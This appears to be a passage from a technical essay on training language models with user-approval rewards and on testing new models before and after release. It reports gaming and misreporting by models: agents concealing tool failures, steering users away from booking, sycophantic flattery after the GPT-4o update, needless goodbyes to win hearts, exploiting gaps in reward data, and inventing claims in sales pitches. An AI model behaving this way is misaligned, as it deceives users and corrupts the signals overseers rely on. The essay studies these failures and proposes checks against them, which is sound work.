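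The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and filter out harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried keeping the harmful conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking environment, the model stopped falsely claiming success and instead learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter often failed to remove these conversations, although it had been instructed to treat hiding an error from the user as deception. In the therapy and politics environments, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

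The study shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often this would happen in a real service. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful advice always had a good experience at first. A language model played the vulnerable users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with real users when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model generally did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed prompts, and users who were randomly given it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions.

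The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A weighted reward shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward is 0.10 higher for candid replies when the user is mistaken, while the thumbs reward is 0.15 higher for agreeing ones. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the candid reply leads by

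$$0.10\,(1-w) - 0.15\,w = 0.10 - 0.25\,w$$

| Weight on thumbs | Lead of the candid reply | Candid replies at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 96.1% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | 54.9% |
| 1 | −0.15 | 30.9% |

At a weight of 0.2, agreement with false beliefs rises from 1.5% to 3.9%, even though the combined reward is still higher for candid answers. Another change that slightly weakened the primary reward would raise agreement further. This fits OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

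Restoring the old model solved the immediate problem. OpenAI hasn't said whether it later removed the thumbs reward, reduced its weight or corrected it another way, and it hasn't published an experiment that isolates the reward's effect. The other changes involved ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer training data, and OpenAI says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. The case is good evidence that users can react favourably to a worse model, but weaker evidence that thumbs data caused the sycophancy.

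### Love reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measurements, because the researchers changed the weight of a single user signal and tested the results on live traffic. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a response, and about 0.1% of responses get one. The researchers chose this signal partly because people who used it were more likely to still be active a week or two later. To predict which responses would get a heart, they trained a reward model called P[Love] on a million responses, 10% of which had one.

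Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live tests. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but different weights for P[Love]. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

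| Weight on P[Love] | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. The reported 95% confidence intervals correspond to increases of 1% to 19% for the lower weight and 19% to 37% for the higher one. The intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one person may send many, so the real uncertainty is larger.

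People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on P[Love] began to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both models trained on P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

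The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If "bye" doubles a response's chance of a heart, using it in an extra 2.1% of responses would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from other changes, and the researchers found that the model's tone had become more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. That may be an improvement for someone who wants company, but P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the extra hearts are not evidence that the answers were more accurate.

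The training procedure can greatly amplify a rare behavior. Han and colleagues had the model write four responses to each prompt, trained it on the one with the highest score, and repeated this with the updated model. Suppose 1% of responses are needless goodbyes and these always score highest. A goodbye is then selected for 3.9% of prompts. If the updated model produces goodbyes as often as they appear in its training data, they are selected for 15% of prompts in the next round and 47% in the one after. A KL penalty and separate training on helpfulness and safety presumably kept the actual share of goodbyes far lower.

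To fix this, Meta's researchers tried several weights for the P[Love] score. At 0.1, they saw no repeated goodbyes and only a small loss of helpfulness, but responses containing "bye" were still almost three times as common as before. For future work, they suggest a stricter rule that rewards a high P[Love] score only if the response also has a high helpfulness score. Suppose a useful answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 on P[Love], and a needless goodbye scores 0.4 and 0.6. A minimum helpfulness of 0.7 excludes the goodbye whatever its P[Love] score, whereas under a weighted sum a large enough P[Love] score can make up for any loss of helpfulness. The researchers haven't tested this rule.

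### Two exploits at Cursor

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on real users' reactions to the current version. Composer edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. Cursor collects the reactions, updates the model and tests it for regressions in about five hours, so it can release several versions a day. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no confidence intervals and doesn't say whether these changes are relative or absolute.

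Cursor discarded examples in which its Composer agent called a tool incorrectly, and the model learned to exploit this gap in the data. Suppose a kept edit earns +1 and a rejected one −1, and the agent fails at a certain kind of task 80% of the time. A valid attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken tool call earns nothing. Training makes valid attempts less likely but doesn't penalize broken calls, so the share of broken calls grows. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the average for a valid attempt. Leaving timeouts out of a log creates the same kind of gap, but here the model learned to produce more of the missing failures.

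In the other exploit, the agent asked clarifying questions instead of editing code. Part of the reward came from its edits, so asking a question avoided the risk of a penalty for bad code. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favoured going back to editing, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. It reports that the editing rate then stabilised, but it doesn't publish the new formula.

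A model can also raise the share of its edits that persist by asking questions instead of attempting difficult edits, just as it can raise its acceptance rate by withholding uncertain suggestions. The 2.28% gain in persistence would be more convincing if Cursor had also reported the number of edits in that test.

Cursor also combines several rewards when it trains Composer in simulated coding tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extra rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating to-do lists and leaving them unfinished. Cursor's engineers add more when they notice new habits, which have included writing long passages of reasoning in code comments and using only the terminal. Such corrections can work well, but each one addresses a problem that somebody has already found.

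### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media companies have more experience with this problem, because they have long ranked posts by predicted clicks, replies and viewing time. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) showed each of 806 Twitter users the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have put first, mixed with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, they asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

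Users valued the engagement-based tweets only slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations), and they valued the political ones less (0.18). The engagement-based tweets also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24), and left readers with a worse opinion of those opponents. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

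Stated preferences are also biased. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by what each user said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell. However, almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. They had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, half of them from the engagement ranking, so a larger selection might give a different result. For a chat model, stated preferences carry a risk similar to that of thumbs data, because people may sincerely say they prefer answers that confirm their views.

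Promoting better content can reduce engagement on one platform and increase it on another. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They compared the platforms' normal rankings with five alternatives, such as promoting posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats or adding reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

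People in the experiment also reported fewer positive experiences on the platforms, even though polarisation fell. Time spent rose in some cases and fell in others. These effects were all small, but they suggest that a developer can't use any one of the three measures as a substitute for the others.

### Models trained to sell, campaign and attract attention

Ranking systems only choose among posts that people have written, whereas a language model can invent a claim that attracts attention. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different backgrounds and chose between them, and training imitated the version that the majority preferred. In the variant below, the model also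 learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the results for harmful content:

| Harmful content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
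| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a product description didn't mention what a watch case was made of, and the trained model advertised the case as soft silicone. In another, a news report gave a death toll of at least 78, and the trained model wrote 80.

El and Zou's abstract reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, but this applies only to Qwen, while Llama's rate fell by 29%. Some of the other increases are too small to be reliable. Across the 1,024 products tested, the number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 13, and its pitches won only about half a percentage point more often than before. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but for Llama these numbers come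 from two different training methods.

The results suggest that what persuades a simulated audience can also persuade people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). They judged which pitch would make them more likely to buy the product, and a buyer can't check a made-up claim about its material until it arrives. El and Zou didn't test a remedy, but an obvious one would be to add a fact check against the product description to the reward, because the developer already has that description.

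### Whether real users expose gaming

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes gaming the reward riskier but also easier to detect. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real programmers are trying to get something done and will object, so each exploit works like a bug report. They add that if the reward measures what users want, raising it produces a better model by definition.

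That last claim depends on users exposing the problem, which is in doubt. In the GPT-4o case, users did expose it within days of the full release, which supports the argument. But users in the earlier A/B test had seemed to like the model, and OpenAI believes that user ratings had probably amplified the sycophancy. The objections that revealed the problem came after the update had reached everyone, so waiting for users to object would be a poor safeguard for a service that gives medical or personal advice.

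Vulnerable users are a harder case for the argument. They approve of the replies that harm them, and the other 98% of users never see those replies, so nobody has a reason to file a bug report. The simulated booking customers were in a similar position, because they couldn't see that the tool had failed and would find out only when they tried to travel.

Some users notice flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects users' accounts, including some in which people stopped chatting casually with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. One user wrote that lonely people begin to accept the flattery. If the users who object to flattery leave, the approval rate rises even though the model hasn't improved.

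Cursor's argument is strongest for its own product, because programmers can run the code, often react within an hour and have little reason to keep an edit that doesn't work. Even there, the reward encouraged both exploits. Cursor caught the needless questions because it was tracking how often the agent edited code, which the reward had not kept from falling.

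## Testing a new model before and after release

Because Cursor was tracking edits as well as the reward, it noticed that its agent was asking needless questions. Developers would rather catch such a problem before it reaches users. The test that requires the fewest resources uses the old model's log to estimate how a new model would have performed on the same traffic.

### Estimating a new policy from an old log

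Suppose the service in the three-reply example is considering a policy that shows A 20% of the time, B 70% and C 10%. It hasn't tried this policy on users, but its log has reactions to all three replies. Importance weights correct for the difference between how often each reply was shown in the log and how often the new policy would show it.

| Reply | Logged propensity | New probability | Weight | Clicks | Weighted clicks |
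|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.70 | 3.89 | 27 | 105 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 4 | 20 |

The 145 weighted clicks give an estimated CTR of 14.5%, compared with 11.1% for the old policy. The effective sample size is about 306, so the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 306 displays of the new policy. The estimated gain of 3.4 percentage points has a standard error of 1.8, so the new policy could still be no better than the old one.

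If the true rates are 10%, 15% and 8%, the new policy's real CTR is 13.3%. The estimate is 1.2 points too high, entirely because C happened to get more clicks in its 20 displays than its true rate predicts.

This calculation is the propensity estimate described earlier, also called the inverse-propensity estimator (IPS). The self-normalised estimator (SN) divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of rows. The doubly robust estimator (DR) also uses a reward model:

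$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\hat r(x_i,\pi)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here r̂ is a reward model's prediction, and r̂(x, π) is its average over the responses that the new policy would give. The direct method uses that average alone. The doubly robust estimator starts with the same average and adds the reward model's errors on the logged responses, weighted to match the new policy.

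All three assume that the prompts and the users' tastes stay the same after release. IPS also needs correct propensities, and every response the new policy might give must have had some chance of appearing in the log. SN has the same requirements and a small bias in small samples, but it corrects for chance variation in how often each response appeared. If C had by chance appeared 30 times with 6 clicks, and A 790 times with 79 clicks, IPS would give 15.5% and SN 14.8%.

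*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) shows that DR is unbiased if either the propensities or the reward model is accurate. This assumes that the reward model was trained on different data from that used for the evaluation, which a developer can arrange by splitting the log. In the next table, the reward model wrongly predicts a CTR of 10% for B and matches the observed rates for A and C. In the last column, a logging fault has also doubled B's recorded propensity.

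| Estimator | Correct propensities | B's propensity recorded as 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Inverse propensity | 14.5% | 9.3% |
| Self-normalised | 14.5% | 14.2% |
| Doubly robust | 14.5% | 12.8% |
| Doubly robust, with B predicted correctly | 14.5% | 14.5% |

The self-normalised estimate stays roughly accurate despite the fault, mostly by luck, because B's CTR is close to the average. But the fault also lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.65, so a developer who checks the average weight will notice the problem.

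A low average weight can also mean that the new policy gives responses that aren't in the log. Suppose it gives B half the time and a new reply, D, the other half. IPS then estimates a CTR of 7.5%, as if nobody would click on D, while SN estimates 15%, as if D were as good as B. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) warns that a developer who trains on SN can therefore end up rewarding a policy for moving away from the data.

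Estimates from logs are also wrong if users chose the model themselves. Suppose experts approve of 60% of either model's answers and novices approve of 80%. If experts make up 80% of the new model's users but only 20% of the old model's, the new model's approval rate is 64% and the old model's is 76%, although the two models are equally good. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a small randomised experiment and a replay of the candidate models on stored prompts are together enough for a fair comparison. The large log then only makes the estimate more precise.

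### Repairs for long text

*VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of importance weights grows exponentially with response length. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested whether smoother weights solve the problem. Their log contained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's responses to 4,961 real prompts. They compared this model with a second run of the same model, a larger Llama model, a version with a different system prompt and a deliberately unhelpful version. They treated GPT-5's scores as the ground truth.

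| Method | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|
| Self-normalised estimate from the log | 38% |
| Inverse propensity with smoothed weights | 47% |
| New responses, scored by a cheap judge | 91% |
| New responses, scored by a calibrated cheap judge | 94% |

Smoothing raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, yet the ranking was still no better than guessing. The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread over the logged responses, and it can be high even if the log lacks responses that the new model writes. Suppose a policy gives A 40% of the time, B 9%, C 1% and D 50%. Every row in the log of three replies (A, B and C) then has a weight of 0.5, so the effective sample size is the full 1,000, although the log has no information about D, which makes up half of the policy's replies.

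Landesberg and Narayan recommend that at least 70% of the logged responses be typical of the model being tested. They found that only 19% to 49% were typical of the models that really differed from the one that produced the logs. Even a second run of that same model had an effective sample of 26% instead of 100%, because the recomputed token probabilities were unreliable.

Landesberg and Narayan prefer to have each new model answer the logged prompts and to score the answers with a cheap judge (GPT-4.1 nano). They then calibrate the judge by replacing each of its scores with the average true score of responses that received it, which requires true scores for only a small sample. Without calibration, the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. They also recommend collecting 50 to 200 true scores for each new model to check that the calibration still holds. This check caught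 the unhelpful model, which the judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study shows that a cheap model can learn to predict a stronger model's scores, which is easier than predicting scores given by people.

Other researchers keep the weights but apply them to groups of similar responses. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) bases the weights on features of a response, and *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) uses groups of similar sentences. If the new model writes two-line notices twice as often as the old one, every two-line notice gets a weight of 2, whatever its wording. This works only if differences in wording within a group hardly affect the reward.

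*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) turns every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then weights the old, labelled responses so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new model's responses, and uses these weights in the doubly robust formula. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in estimates of how often people prefer a model's response to a competitor's.

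| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| Doubly robust | 8.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge | 15.3 | 22.8 | 15.9 |

For Claude, OTROPE's error varied so much between repetitions (a standard deviation of 7.7 points) that its lead is unreliable. Xiang and colleagues also had no token probabilities, so they used a classifier to estimate the weights for the first two methods. Those methods may do better with stored propensities. OTROPE assumes that the judge makes similar errors on responses with similar meanings. This assumption could fail for two office notices that differ only in the reopening day, because they would count as similar even though one is wrong.

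OTROPE covers only single responses. For agents, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates whole runs with a learned model of the environment.

### Replaying logged conversations

A developer can also use the log to look for bad behaviour without estimating any reward. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the candidate model write a new one. Automated graders then count undesired behaviours, such as lying about tools.

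OpenAI tested this on about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered its predictions for 20 behaviours before release, but it made its predictions for earlier models retrospectively. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about 10. That is accurate enough to detect a fivefold increase in most behaviours, but not to certify that a rare one is absent. The method can't measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it replays only one response per conversation.

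The old conversations may also differ from those that the new model attracts. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a comparison on old prompts can therefore rank two models differently from a live trial. Suppose the old model satisfies 80% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, while the new one satisfies 82% and 60%. If 10% of requests are hard, the old model satisfies 76% overall and the new one 79.8%. But if users start bringing the new model more hard requests, so that they make up 40% of its total, it satisfies only 73.2% overall. That is lower than the old model's 76%, even though the new model is better at both kinds of request.

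### Checks that don't share the training reward

A test that uses the training reward repeats the reward's mistakes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that a judge can score the worse model higher if its accuracy differs between the two models. Suppose 60% of the old model's answers are good, and the judge passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. The old model's pass rate is 58%. If only 55% of the new model's answers are good, but its confident style leads the judge to pass 30% of the bad ones, its pass rate is 63%.

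Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, argues that a team should skip the live trial only if offline results have predicted live ones for similar changes. In 183 past experiments from the news site Upworthy, offline results predicted live ones so poorly that his rule required a live trial for every change.

Across ten models, Meta's P[Love] scores correlated at 0.95 with live Love reactions. Han and colleagues note that none of the ten had been trained directly on P[Love]. The correlation is weaker evidence for a model that has been, because it may learn to produce responses that raise the score without earning Love reactions. Han and colleagues recommend using the score only together with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

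A second reward model is the cheapest such check, provided that it learned from different people, as Meta's helpfulness model did from annotators.

Expert readers can find faults that nobody has thought to measure. They should compare the old and new models' responses to the same prompts without knowing which model wrote which. Reading 300 random responses from the new model gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of its responses. The developer also has to decide in advance which objections will stop a release. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update even though expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

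To test for agreement with false claims, a developer can take 500 questions that both the old and new models answer correctly and ask each one again with the user asserting a wrong answer. If the old model keeps the right answer 90% of the time and the new one 84%, the difference is about 2.8 standard errors. Repeating the test with the user asserting the right answer can reveal whether a model has learned to contradict users even when they are right. Public sycophancy tests barely detected the harm to the simulated therapy users, so the test set should also include longer conversations with vulnerable simulated users.

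Task outcomes, such as whether the code runs or the refund went through, are the strongest check where they exist.

### Designing the live trial

A live trial randomly assigns users to the old or the new model and compares the results. The assignment should be by user, because someone who gets replies from both models in one conversation may react to the mixture.

To detect a change from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level), each group needs about

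$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independent impressions. For a rise from 3.1% to 3.3%, roughly the difference in the AdLlama trial, that is about 120,000 per group.

Impressions from the same user are not independent, because some users click much more often than others. If each user contributes m impressions and the correlation between impressions from the same user is ρ, the required number of impressions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 impressions per user and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 237,000 impressions from 12,000 users.

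Real users contribute unequal numbers of impressions, which matters for ratios such as CTR, as *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) explains. The delta method, which *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) and *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) both recommend, handles this by working with totals per user. If user i has Sᵢ clicks on Nᵢ impressions, there are k users, and the overall rate is R, then

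$$\mathrm{Var}(R)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S_i-R\,N_i)}{k\,\bar N^2}$$

where N̄ is the average number of impressions per user. The correction can change a conclusion. If correlation within users doubled the variance in Meta's trial, the 9.7% gain in Love reactions would no longer be statistically significant (p = 0.13 instead of 0.034), while the 28% gain would still be.

Before a trial starts, the developer should choose its length, a main measure, and a set of guardrail measures that must not get worse. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes an example in which a team wanted to replace two models with one. The first live experiment showed a fall in accepted suggestions, so the team trained the model further to try to correct it. The team did not adjust its p-values for the number of measures or candidates. With 20 independent measures and no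 real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 64%, so a surprising gain on a secondary measure needs a second trial.

### Delayed effects and harm to a few

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that Meta tests every model update on users, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and reads the results after only one week. A week is long enough to measure clicks but may give a misleading picture of habits. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft trial with about 300,000 users per group in which page views fell significantly in the first week, but the difference was no longer significant by the end of the third.

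Flattery could do the opposite, pleasing people at first and driving them away later. A developer can check by comparing how many users in each group return after a month. Detecting a fall from 60% to 59% takes about 38,000 users per group. The count has to include everyone originally assigned, because leaving out those who quit would make a model that drives people away look popular.

To measure effects that take even longer to appear, a developer can keep a small random group of users on the old model for several months. *SQR* (2018) advises against doing this by default, because developers learn nothing from many such groups, but recommends it when there is a strong reason to expect users' behaviour to change over time. Training on approval is probably such a reason. If the service releases ten updates during those months, the comparison measures their combined effect.

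An average can also hide serious harm. If satisfaction rises by 1 point for 98% of users and falls by 20 points for the other 2%, the average still rises by 0.6 points. Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% takes about 90 affected users per group. If they make up 2% of traffic, each group needs about 4,500 users, and the developer has to know which of them to compare. Useful ways to divide the data include language, experience with the service and type of request. At Meta, Love reactions increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, so the average increase of 28% is a poor guide to how the model handles factual questions.

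Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, found a possible case of hidden harm in a health assistant's logs. They estimated the effect of a few choices, such as whether to use a tool, so they didn't have to multiply weights over long text. Always using a tool had the highest estimated reward overall (0.30, compared with 0.04 for never using one). But for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, it lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. The result is a reason to check subgroups, but it can't be generalized to all such users because the study had only seven users in four groups and the researchers had to reconstruct the propensities.

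Checking 20 subgroups produces about one false alarm on average. The developer can confirm a result in a new sample before acting if the possible harm is minor, but stopping first and confirming afterwards is safer when serious harm is possible.

### Warning signs

A team should agree on its response to each warning sign before the trial begins, when nobody has a good result to defend.

| What is observed | Likely cause | Next check | Stop the release? |
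|---|---|---|---|
| The training reward rises, but a separate reward model or expert readers prefer the old model | The policy exploits errors in the reward model | Read the highest-scoring responses; test earlier checkpoints | Yes |
| The estimate from the log is high, but the average weight is far from 1 or few logged responses resemble the new ones | Wrong propensities or poor coverage | Check the logging; score new responses to the same prompts | Not by itself, but ignore the estimate |
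| The model agrees with more false claims | Users approve of agreement | Repeat with true claims; lower the weight on approval | Yes |
| Clicks rise, but purchases or completed tasks do not | Misleading or attention-seeking text | Compare claims with the source; measure outcomes per user | Yes, if claims are false; otherwise hold |
| The acceptance rate rises, but the number of suggestions or edits falls | The model avoids difficult attempts | Count accepted and retained work per user | Hold until the count is known |
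| Timeouts or broken tool calls rise along with the reward | The reward leaves out failures | Recalculate over all requests | Yes |
| A stock phrase becomes several times as common | The phrase often accompanies rewarded responses | Read examples from each type of request | Hold; stop if it disrupts conversations |
| The average improves, but one group does worse | The model treats that group differently, or chance | Read that group's conversations; repeat in a new sample | Yes, if the harm could be serious |
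| Offline tests favour the new model, but the live trial favours the old one | Users changed their requests, or the judge is biased | Compare results within each type of request | Hold |
| The effect shrinks from week to week | Novelty | Extend the trial | No, but don't expand it yet |
| The groups differ in size although assignment was equal | A fault in assignment or logging | Fix the fault and restart the trial | Yes, until the trial is valid |
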